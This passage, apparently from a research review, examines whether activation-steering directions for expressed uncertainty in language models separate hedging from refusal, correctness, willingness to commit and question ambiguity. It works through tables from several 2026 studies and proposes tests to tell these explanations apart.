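| Llama-3.1-70B | Three models, three datasets | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
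| Subjective phrases | Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Universal phrases | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Both tested pairings are in the same column. The paper compares directions for the other three labellers but reports no steering with them. The published version of the paper by Ji and colleagues also mentions a human evaluation of the uncertainty scores, but that evaluation concerns the scorer's accuracy, not the choice of labeller for extraction.

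Filling in the rest of the top row would take little work, because researchers would only need to rescore the existing steered answers with the other judges and the phrase lists. Embedding similarity would be the most useful grader to add, because it differs most from the judge that labelled the data. Human raters and a word list could form two more columns.

A complete grid would also show how much each scorer's own errors inflate its results. In the three-coordinate example, the first judge's score rises by 1.41 when that judge also labels the data and by 0.71 when the second labeller does. The difference of 0.71 comes from f, the error that only the first judge makes. If the two labellers made exactly the same error, all four pairings would give 1.41, so the grid could not show this inflation.

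Psychologists have faced this problem with personality tests. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, a table of correlations between at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. A good measure should agree with other methods of measuring the same trait (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other traits, even those that use the same method (discriminant validity).

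Suppose people's self-rated sociability correlates at 0.4 with their friends' ratings of it, but at 0.6 with their self-rated honesty. The self-ratings may then mostly reflect how favourably people describe themselves. The 0.4 correlation alone would have looked like modest support for the test.

The grid of labellers and graders covers only one trait, hedging, so it can show whether different methods agree but not whether they distinguish hedging from other traits. To test the latter, researchers could add a second trait such as apology, extract a direction for each trait with two different labellers, and grade all the steered answers for both traits. A hedging direction should raise both methods' hedging scores more than it raises either method's apology score.

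The two phrase lists, for subjective and universal uncertainty, come close to providing a second trait for comparison. Almost all trivia questions have known answers, so universal uncertainty should be rare in these data. Yet sorting the answers by either list produced similar directions. Ji and colleagues present this as evidence of consistency, but by Campbell and Fiske's reasoning it could also mean that the scorer doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, perhaps because both lists just detect replies that contain no answer.

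A more favourable explanation is that the model uses one direction for both "I don't know" and "nobody knows". This is plausible because both give a listener little reason to believe any particular answer. The similar directions fit either explanation, but a set of questions that really are unsolved would help to tell the two explanations apart.

### Relabelling for truthfulness

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, ran a similar relabelling check for truthfulness but graded the result without an LLM judge. Their method uses steering vectors to permanently change a model's weights. It strengthens the attention heads and neurons whose average output points along the vector and weakens those whose average output points the opposite way.

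The researchers built the vectors from Llama-3-8B's answers to part of TruthfulQA. QwQ-32B labelled each answer as truthful or hallucinated, and the researchers took the differences between the two groups' mean activations. Unlike Ji and colleagues, they averaged activations over the answer's tokens, so the answer's wording could directly affect the vectors.

To test the labels, Sun and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 relabel all 408 answers with the same judging prompt. The two judges agreed on 342 of them, or 83.8%.

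| | Claude: truthful | Claude: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ: truthful | 222 | 55 |
| QwQ: hallucinated | 11 | 120 |

Agreement is lower after correcting for chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. In 55 of the 66 disagreements, QwQ accepted an answer that Claude rejected, so changing the labeller mainly changed the standard for counting an answer as truthful rather than hallucinated.

These counts give a correlation of 0.68 between the two sets of labels. By the rule for weighted sums, two mean differences built from these labels would have a cosine of about 0.68 even if the activations had no connection with truthfulness. A cosine that high therefore means little, and testing what the new vectors do is more informative. The researchers did this by repeating the whole procedure with Claude's labels, keeping the settings they had chosen for QwQ's.

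| Version of Llama-3-8B | TruthfulQA | Grade-school mathematics | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3% | 74.7% | 65.8% |
| Edited with QwQ's labels | 53.1% | 68.5% | 62.7% |
| Edited with Claude's labels | 50.6% | 73.2% | 66.3% |

The mathematics benchmark is one of the three in the last column. The TruthfulQA score is the share of questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to a plausible false one. This comparison uses neither judge, so the score can't rise just because the grader makes the same errors as the labeller.

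Both versions improved on TruthfulQA, by 12.8 and 10.3 points. The difference is hard to interpret because the settings favoured QwQ's labels and the paper gives no margin of error for this score. The side effects differed more clearly, with accuracy in mathematics falling by 6.2 points with QwQ's labels and by 1.5 with Claude's. Two labellers can therefore produce vectors with similar main effects but different side effects, which a comparison of main effects alone would not show.

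Sun and colleagues point out that agreement between judges shows consistency rather than correctness, and that they tested only one alternative judge on one model. The judges also used the same prompt, as they probably did in Ji and colleagues' study.

Expressed uncertainty has no reference answers, but a similar grader is possible. Researchers could write a hedged and a plain version of the same answer and measure

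log P("Hmm, maybe Bournemouth") − log P("Bournemouth"),

where P is the probability the model gives to each reply. Steering toward doubt should raise this difference. No judge would be involved, and a refusal could not count as a success because neither version is one. The two versions differ in length, but subtracting the unsteered difference would cancel any constant effect of that. The result would still depend on which hedges the researchers chose, so they would need many pairs.

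### Extraction from other datasets

Researchers can also keep the same labeller and change the data. Ji and colleagues chose their layers partly because the directions from the three datasets were similar at those layers. They also used the direction from TriviaQA to steer answers to the other two datasets. The table compares the TriviaQA direction with the combined direction from all three datasets when each is used in the same method for reducing confident errors in Llama-3.1-8B.

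| Dataset | Measure | Unsteered | TriviaQA direction | Combined direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Confident errors | 40.2% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| NQ-Open | Doubt in wrong answers | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| NQ-Open | Doubt in correct answers | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| PopQA | Confident errors | 33.7% | 22.4% | 21.6% |
| PopQA | Doubt in wrong answers | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| PopQA | Doubt in correct answers | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

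The TriviaQA direction matched the combined one on NQ-Open. On PopQA, it produced 93% of the combined direction's reduction in confident errors but was somewhat less selective, adding less doubt to wrong answers and more to correct ones.

A direction extracted only from TriviaQA can't contain a difference between datasets, yet it worked almost as well as the combined direction. The effect therefore doesn't depend much on whether the combined direction partly separates PopQA questions from the rest.

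However, all three datasets consist of short factual questions, so a direction that tracks obscurity would probably transfer between them, just as one that tracks doubt would. The same kind of judge also labelled and graded the answers throughout.

No steering test changed both the labeller and the data, which the relabelling checks and transfer tests changed separately. Ji and colleagues did compare the directions from different datasets under each scoring method, and the cosine similarities were again high. A stricter test would be to extract a direction from TriviaQA with embedding labels, use it to steer answers to PopQA, and have people grade the answers.

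### Transfer to other tasks and model versions

Miao and Ungar tested transfer between less similar tasks, but they measured stated confidence rather than expressed uncertainty. They extracted vectors only from MATH's competition mathematics problems and applied them to TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Each cell below lists the average confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, at steering strengths of −0.75, 0 and 0.75.

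| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6, 18.7, 76.2 | 6.0, 24.2, 76.5 | 5.6, 21.9, 75.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.1, 33.8, 86.4 | 10.8, 41.0, 85.0 | 12.9, 43.2, 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3, 64.0, 68.8 | 52.7, 59.2, 64.3 | 52.2, 59.6, 62.9 |

The ratings moved in the expected direction in all nine cases, so the vectors don't depend on mathematical notation or the format of the problems. But the average unsteered ratings are lower than in Miao and Ungar's main steering experiment. They should match apart from sampling noise, because a strength of zero adds nothing to the activations. Llama's averages are 19 to 24 here and 48 to 52 in the main experiment, and Mistral's are lower by 11 to 26 points. Something else must have changed between the experiments, perhaps the prompt or the sample of questions, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

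Comparing the two experiments is therefore unsafe for Llama and Mistral, but more reasonable for Qwen, whose unsteered ratings agree to within three points. The table shows how far the ratings moved between the lowest and highest strengths. The vectors in the main experiment apparently came from each task's own data.

| Task (Qwen2.5-7B) | Vector from MATH | Vector in the main experiment | Share of the effect |
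|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10.5 | 14.8 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 11.6 | 22.3 | 52% |
| TruthfulQA | 10.7 | 11.5 | 93% |

The MATH vector kept between half and nearly all of the effect, so each vector seems to be partly general and partly specific to its task. However, every task used the same rating scale, so a vector that merely made larger numbers more likely would also transfer.

Miao and Ungar also extracted vectors from base models and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions, with these average ratings:

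| Strength α | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 11.4 | 37.6 | 38.6 |
| −0.50 | 39.2 | 46.7 | 75.5 |
| −0.25 | 85.8 | 50.0 | 86.5 |
| 0 | 87.8 | 63.2 | 88.4 |
| 0.25 | 92.3 | 80.5 | 90.3 |
| 0.50 | 94.4 | 86.6 | 94.1 |
| 0.75 | 95.8 | 90.2 | 98.6 |

The vectors still worked, which supports the researchers' view that the direction partly survives instruction tuning. However, the effect was far from linear in steering strength. In Llama, a strength of −0.25 lowered the average rating by only 2 points, while −0.50 lowered it by nearly 49. Testing only one small negative strength would have made it look as if the vector barely transferred.

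An instruction-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so the two are far from independent. This shared origin also makes the test possible, since a vector from one model family generally has no meaning in another's activation space.

The same transfer is worth testing for expressed uncertainty. Ji and colleagues extracted their directions only from instruction-tuned models, which have learned stock refusals such as "I am unable to verify". A base model probably uses these refusals much less, so a direction extracted from its hedged and plain answers should be less affected by them. If adding this direction made the instruction-tuned model hedge but still answer, the effect would be hard to attribute to trained refusals.

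## Telling expressed uncertainty apart from refusal, correctness and ambiguity

Several extraction methods can agree on a direction that represents something other than expressed uncertainty. The main alternatives are refusal, incorrectness, reluctance to stand by an answer, and ambiguity in the question.

### Hedging and refusing after steering

Ji and colleagues want models to hedge by degrees, and contrast this with earlier work that teaches models to abstain. But their steering also made models abstain more. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on NQ-Open from 9.1% to 19.6%, and Mistral-7B's on PopQA from 15.4% to 43.6%.

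Their error rates show how much of the improvement came from each change. Before steering, they count every wrong answer as a confident error, because wrong answers that hedged without refusing were rare. After steering, they report confident errors and all wrong answers separately. The fall in confident errors therefore splits into two parts:

fall = (wrong before − wrong after) + (wrong after − confident errors after)

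The first bracket covers wrong answers that the model no longer gives, and the second covers those it still gives but now hedges. For Llama on NQ-Open, wrong answers fell from 40.2% to 32.7%, and 26.2 points of that remainder were still confident. The fall of 14.0 points is therefore 7.5 points of wrong answers that disappeared and 6.5 points that became hedged. Correct answers also fell, so on balance the wrong answers that disappeared became refusals. The table gives both parts, in percentage points, for every model and dataset.

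| Model | TriviaQA: disappeared + hedged | NQ-Open: disappeared + hedged | PopQA: disappeared + hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1 + 2.2 | 7.5 + 6.5 | 10.5 + 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4 + 7.1 | 5.3 + 6.1 | 25.7 + 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5 + 11.0 | 5.1 + 9.7 | 6.5 + 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.3 + 1.7 | 1.7 + 1.7 | 6.2 + 7.2 |

Hedging accounts for 46% of the total fall overall, but for 76% with Qwen on TriviaQA and only 13% with Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA. The direction can therefore make a model hedge without refusing, but in some settings it mostly makes the model refuse.

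The new refusals mainly replaced wrong answers. On NQ-Open, Llama's refusals rose by 10.5 points, a net 7.5 from wrong answers and 3.0 from correct ones. If they had replaced answers at random, more than half would have replaced correct ones. But a detector had already picked out the questions likely to get a confident wrong answer, so this result doesn't show that the direction itself is selective.

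Refusals may also explain why wrong answers expressed more uncertainty after steering, which seemed to be the clearest advantage of the feature over random vectors. Ji and colleagues average expressed uncertainty over "incorrect responses" without saying whether these include refusals. If they do, refusals made up 18.5% of Llama's incorrect responses on NQ-Open before steering and 37.5% after it. A refusal scores 1, so this increase alone could raise the average by up to 0.19, and the reported rise is 0.17. By the same calculation, refusals could explain the whole rise in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and at least 60% of it in the others. Averaging only over questions that the model answered both before and after steering would remove the effect of refusals.

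### A direction built mostly from refusals

Sadeghi and Becker study a direction known to consist largely of refusal. They asked three models 4,000 PopQA questions, allowed "I don't know" as a reply, and collected each model's most likely answer and five sampled answers to each question. Their direction for "unknown" is the average activation for questions where none of the six answers was correct, minus the average for questions where at least one was.

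The models declined most of the questions, so refusals make up 82% of the first group for Llama-3.1-8B, 92% for Qwen3.5-9B and 68% for Gemma-3-12B. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, the direction mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly.

They then steered the model toward "unknown" and counted how many answers turned into refusals. When none of the six answers is correct, they call a wrong answer an *uncertain error* if at most two of the five samples repeat it, and a *confident error* if at least four do. "Confident" therefore refers to how consistently the model repeats an answer, not to how it words it. The table gives the rise in refusals in percentage points. The random direction had the same side effect on unrelated text as the "unknown" direction.

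| Answer before steering | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain error, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident error | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answer | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering a model toward refusal can look like making it express uncertainty where it should, because the model refuses mainly on questions where its answers vary. If an LLM judge scores refusals as highly uncertain, expressed uncertainty would appear to match semantic uncertainty more closely after steering, even if the model never hedged.

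Confident errors, the wrong answers a model gives every time, can help distinguish a hedging direction from the "unknown" direction. A model can add "maybe" to such an answer without withdrawing it, so a hedging direction should change the wording of confident errors too. The "unknown" direction left nearly all of them as answers.

The "unknown" direction also did little to bring out knowledge the models already had. When the most likely answer was wrong but one of the sampled answers was right, steering with it corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the answers in the three models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for the random direction. Each group had only 33 to 71 questions, so the differences may be due to chance.

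Steering only on questions that a probe flagged reduced the share of correct answers replaced by refusals from 7% to 2% in Llama, while keeping 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. In Gemma, it kept 95% of the gain but saved hardly any correct answers, because unrestricted steering had replaced few of them.

Both research teams extracted a mean-difference vector for Llama-3.1-8B from PopQA questions, at neighbouring layers and at the end of the prompt, so the cosine between the two vectors would be easy to compute. A high value would suggest that, on PopQA, the direction for expressed uncertainty is largely a refusal direction. Building a direction from wrong answers alone would show how much of the effect remains without refusals, but Sadeghi and Becker did not do this.

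### Correctness and semantic uncertainty

A direction could also track how likely the model is to be right. In the model's answers, expressed uncertainty is only loosely related to semantic uncertainty. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation ranged from 0.05 on PopQA to 0.59 on TriviaQA.

The value for PopQA is hard to interpret because Llama refused 42.8% of the questions. A question that the model always refuses has an expressed uncertainty of 1 but a semantic entropy near 0. Suppose 30 out of 100 questions have an expressed uncertainty of 0.1 and an entropy of 0.3, another 30 have an expressed uncertainty of 0.3 and an entropy of 1.5, and the model always refuses the other 40. The correlation is 1 across the 60 answered questions but −0.53 across all 100. Hedging could therefore follow semantic uncertainty quite closely on PopQA while the overall correlation is near zero.

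After steering, the correlation rose to 0.63 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on NQ-Open and 0.34 on PopQA. But semantic entropy helps set the steering strength, so any direction that raises the judge's score should have a similar effect. The rise is therefore not evidence that the direction contains information about semantic uncertainty.

In Llama, expressed uncertainty also predicts errors less well than semantic uncertainty does. A classifier that used only expressed uncertainty separated wrong answers from other replies with AUROCs of 0.72, 0.54 and 0.62 on the three datasets, compared with 0.79, 0.65 and 0.71 for semantic entropy. Refusals counted as "other replies", so these scores may partly come from recognising questions the model refuses.

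### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar found that the probe directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine below 0.04 between the two probes' weights. Both probes predicted well on test questions. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe had an R² of 0.55 for the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct, and the confidence probe had an R² of 0.85 for the confidence rating.

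Many different vectors can predict the same quantity about equally well, so comparing one pair could miss a similarity between others. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten predictive directions for each quantity, one after another, and measured the angles between the two ten-dimensional spaces. The average angle was between 76.0° and 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° ± 0.8° for random spaces of the same size. In the layer with the smallest average angle, the spaces overlap only slightly more than chance would explain.

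This does not make accuracy and confidence independent. The covariance between the readings of two probes is

w₁ᵀ Σ w₂,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Take the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. If the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 across questions, so do the two readings. The mean differences were less separate than the probes, with a cosine of up to +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating.

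When Miao and Ungar also asked the model for a solution, the sign reversed, to −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that signs of effort inflate the model's confidence on difficult problems. But they asked for the rating first and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reversal therefore can't reflect the reasoning that the model goes on to write, though it might reflect preparation for solving the problem.

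A simpler explanation is that the model gave higher ratings to problems it then got wrong. The correlation between the labels affects the cosine, as it does for the directions from two labellers, so a negative correlation lowers the cosine whatever the model represents. Comparing ratings with accuracy under each prompt would show how much of the reversal this correlation explains.

These experiments make it plausible that wording and accuracy also have separate directions, but they don't test this. The prompt would matter here too. Ji and colleagues asked the model to hedge, and the cosine between the wording and accuracy directions could be quite different without that instruction.

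### Willingness to commit

A direction might instead represent whether the model will stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026) tested this in two phases in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the first, a model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate step. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The first phase did not mention the later choice.

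Kumaran measures

gap = AUROC for the later choice − AUROC for correctness.

Across eight models, including GPT-4o and several reasoning models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average gap of +0.16. For confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer tokens, the average gap was close to zero.

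*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had already found a similar pattern in four models. Stated confidence was worse than calibrated token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, but adding it to those probabilities improved predictions of when a model would abstain.

Stated confidence can show a positive gap without containing a separate willingness to commit. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, confidence perfectly predicts whether it answers, however well it predicts correctness. For the four models that answered without writing out their reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder predicted the later choice to answer or abstain with a median AUROC of 0.64, and correctness with a median of 0.49. Kumaran takes this as evidence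 that stated confidence has a component tied to commitment rather than correctness.

Ordinary errors in self-assessment could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's confidence is z + e, where z is real evidence about the answer, e is an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and equal spread. The answer is correct when z is above 0, and the model commits when z + e is above 0.

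| Predictor | AUROC for committing | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, z + e | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Remainder after removing z | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The gap is 0.17, and the remainder predicts the choice but not correctness, even though this model has no separate willingness to commit. It uses the same mistaken estimate for its rating and its choice. Kumaran's results therefore show that ratings and choices share something that does not predict correctness, but they do not establish what it is. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate of correctness can still count as confidence.

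The internal evidence comes mainly from Gemma 4 31B. Just after the answer, a probe for the later choice reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one for correctness reached only 0.66, and the cosine between their weights was −0.01. At the end of the question, where Ji and colleagues take their activations, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the commitment signal appeared only after the model had answered. But Kumaran's models had to answer first, while Ji and colleagues' models could refuse immediately, so the signal at the end of the question may be stronger in their setting.

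The activations in Gemma 4 also formed two clusters along the direction for the later choice. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% in which the model abstained. Two clusters are consistent with a choice between two options, although a probe trained to separate two classes tends to exaggerate such clusters. If a direction captures degrees of hedging, mildly hedged answers should fall between plain and heavily hedged ones along it.

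Kumaran also tested causation by steering with the mean difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, after removing its component along a similar vector for token probabilities. Steering toward low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Steering with the part of the token-probability vector orthogonal to the confidence vector also changed the abstention rate, so the choice to abstain depends on more than one direction.

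Kumaran and colleagues had interpreted stated confidence as a self-evaluation of the answer, because activations after the answer predict that confidence much better than token probabilities do. Both interpretations could be right, since a model could evaluate its answer inaccurately and then use the result to decide whether to stand by the answer.

We can't infer much about wording from either interpretation. The answers in the earlier study contained no hedges, and in Kumaran's later study the model could show its answer or withhold it, but not show it with a warning. Adding that third option would reveal whether the model hedges its low-confidence answers or whether confidence affects only its decision to answer.

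### Ambiguity in the question

A model may answer "Where is the bank?" with doubt even if it knows where both the riverbank and the town's bank are, because the question has two readings. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) looked for directions that represent this kind of ambiguity.

One study used pairs of sentences that differ by a few words, such as the ambiguous "John and Anna are married" and the clearer "John and Anna are married to each other". It computed separate mean differences for pragmatic, lexical, scopal and syntactic ambiguity, using 907 pairs for extraction and 226 for validation. This design keeps the topic nearly constant and needs no judge to score the model's answers, but the clearer sentence is often longer.

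To test a vector, they asked the model whether a sentence s is ambiguous and computed

ψ(s) = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

The steering effect is ψ with a positive push minus ψ with a negative push of equal strength. *Selectivity* is the average effect on ambiguous sentences minus the average effect on clear ones. A vector that favoured "Yes" equally for all sentences would have zero selectivity. The most selective layers were usually in the lower middle of the model, whereas Ji and colleagues' directions come from the second half. Nikas and colleagues describe their vectors' effect as selective but weak.

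They then used the vectors to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of NQ-Open questions annotated for ambiguity. Confidence here is the length-adjusted probability of the answer. Their method, DART, fine-tunes the model while discouraging changes to its activations outside the space spanned by the ambiguity vectors.

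| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.543 |
| Steering with an ambiguity vector | 0.458 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
| DART with random vectors | 0.136 |
| DART with ambiguity vectors | 0.090 |

Steering helped only slightly, although the added vector was twice as long as a typical activation. The overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers fell from 0.554 to 0.504. A vector that large could lower an overconfident model's probabilities just by disrupting the model, and the table doesn't include a random steering vector for comparison. In fine-tuning, random vectors produced 90% of the improvement that ambiguity vectors did.

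The effect on stated confidence was even weaker. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, steering Llama-3.3-70B barely changed the calibration of its ratings. An ambiguity vector can still change how doubtful a reply sounds. In one example, the prompt asked when the current Dalai Lama was born and told the model to mention any ambiguity. The steered model called the question slightly ambiguous, invented a 15th Dalai Lama born in 1965, and lowered its confidence from 5 to 4 out of 5. It still chose the right year, 1935.

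A judge would probably score this reply as more doubtful than the original, so an ambiguity vector could pass a steering test for expressed uncertainty. Nikas and colleagues note that they did not contrast ambiguity with uncertainty or difficulty. They also warn that better calibration does not prove the vectors represent ambiguity itself.

### One direction or several

Models may represent doubt differently depending on its source. Ji and colleagues list underspecified questions, controversial topics, ethical dilemmas and ignorance as possible sources, but leave this question to future work. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) propose four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness (missing knowledge), conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

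They extract a direction for each category from words, without using questions or answers:

1. They take 61 words for doubt and 348 words for certainty from published lists, and a sentence-embedding model sorts them into the four categories.
2. For each word a, they start from the vector w_a that the model uses at its last layer to score that word as the next token.
3. They carry this vector back to an earlier layer as J̄ᵀw_a. The matrix J̄ is an average over many texts of how small changes at the earlier layer affect the last one.
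4. In each category, they average the vectors for doubt and subtract the average for certainty.
5. They adjust the four resulting directions until all are at right angles.

The cosines before step 5 are relevant to whether the model distinguishes the four kinds of uncertainty, but the right angles afterwards are not evidence of this, because step 5 produces them. Two directions with a cosine of 0.8 would also end up at right angles, and each adjusted direction would still have a cosine of 0.89 with its original.

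Braun and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that induce one kind of uncertainty without naming it, then found which words each difference in activations favoured. The difference for ambiguity favoured "ambiguous", the one for conflicting evidence favoured "controversial", and the one for general uncertainty favoured "dubious". The difference for incompleteness favoured "cannot" and "unable", which are typical of refusals. Uncertainty about trivia mostly comes from missing knowledge, so even a well-extracted direction for it may lie close to the direction for refusal.

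They tested how well the directions predict wrong answers in three reasoning models. Longer reasoning often accompanies errors, and length alone predicted them with an average AUROC of 0.69. Comparing only replies of similar length reduced this to 0.52. In the same comparison, the score from the four directions reached 0.66, 0.67 and 0.68 in the three models. Multiplying that score by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions gave 0.68, 0.71 and 0.68.

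The directions do more than detect the listed words. Without length control, counting the doubt words gave AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.63, while in Gemma 4 the combined score reached 0.69 on reasoning that contained none of those words. But these tests measure how well the scores predict correctness, not doubtful wording, and the main tables do not compare using four directions with using one. Braun and colleagues also steered along each direction separately. The replies they print, in which the model hesitates over simple questions, suggest that several directions can produce doubt.

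One direction might still be enough to control the wording if different sources of doubt feed into a common signal before the model writes. To test this, researchers could extract a direction for hedging separately from obscure, ambiguous and controversial questions. If every pair of these unit vectors has a cosine of c, the best single direction accounts for

(1 + 2c)/3

of their total squared length. This is 87% when c is 0.8 but only 53% when c is 0.3. They could also use each direction to steer answers to the other two kinds of question. If all three worked equally well everywhere, one direction would be enough in practice, even if the model keeps the sources separate in earlier layers.

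### Comparisons that separate expressed uncertainty from its rivals

The most useful cases for testing each rival explanation are those where it does not vary with the uncertainty expressed in the wording. For refusal, researchers need answers that hedge without refusing. They could keep only questions for which every sampled reply names an answer, split them into two sets by how heavily the replies hedge, and match the sets on dataset, subject popularity and accuracy. Removing refusals before the split also avoids the effect of the rule that gives them the judge's highest uncertainty score. Hedged answers may be scarce, so researchers may have to prompt the model to always name its best guess.

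Researchers could then steer along the new direction and measure the probability of three fixed replies: "Bournemouth", "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" and "I don't know". A hedging direction should make the second reply more likely relative to both of the others, whereas a refusal direction should mainly raise the probability of the third.

They could also adapt Kumaran's method and remove the component along a refusal direction s, a vector of length 1:

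r′ = r − (r·s)s

If the uncertainty direction r has unit length and a cosine of 0.8 with the refusal direction s, removing its component along s leaves a remainder r′ of length 0.6. If steering along r′ still adds hedges, refusal cannot be the whole explanation. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, because s may itself contain some hedging.

To separate expressed uncertainty from correctness, researchers can compare hedged and plain answers separately among right and wrong ones, then average the two differences:

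Δ = ½[(hedged right − plain right) + (hedged wrong − plain wrong)]

Each term is an average activation. Both sides of each comparison are equally accurate, so correctness cannot cause the difference, although difficulty could. Matching the two sides on the share of sampled answers that are correct would control for difficulty more closely.

To test whether a direction represents only willingness to commit, researchers need hedged and plain answers that the model later chooses to show to a user. If the direction still separates the hedged answers from the plain ones, it represents more than the decision to answer. To test for ambiguity, researchers could pair "Who won the Grand National?" with "Who won the 2013 Grand National?" and select pairs in which the model answers both questions plainly. The first question should have a higher projection onto a direction for ambiguity, while the two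 questions should have similar projections onto a direction for expressed uncertainty.
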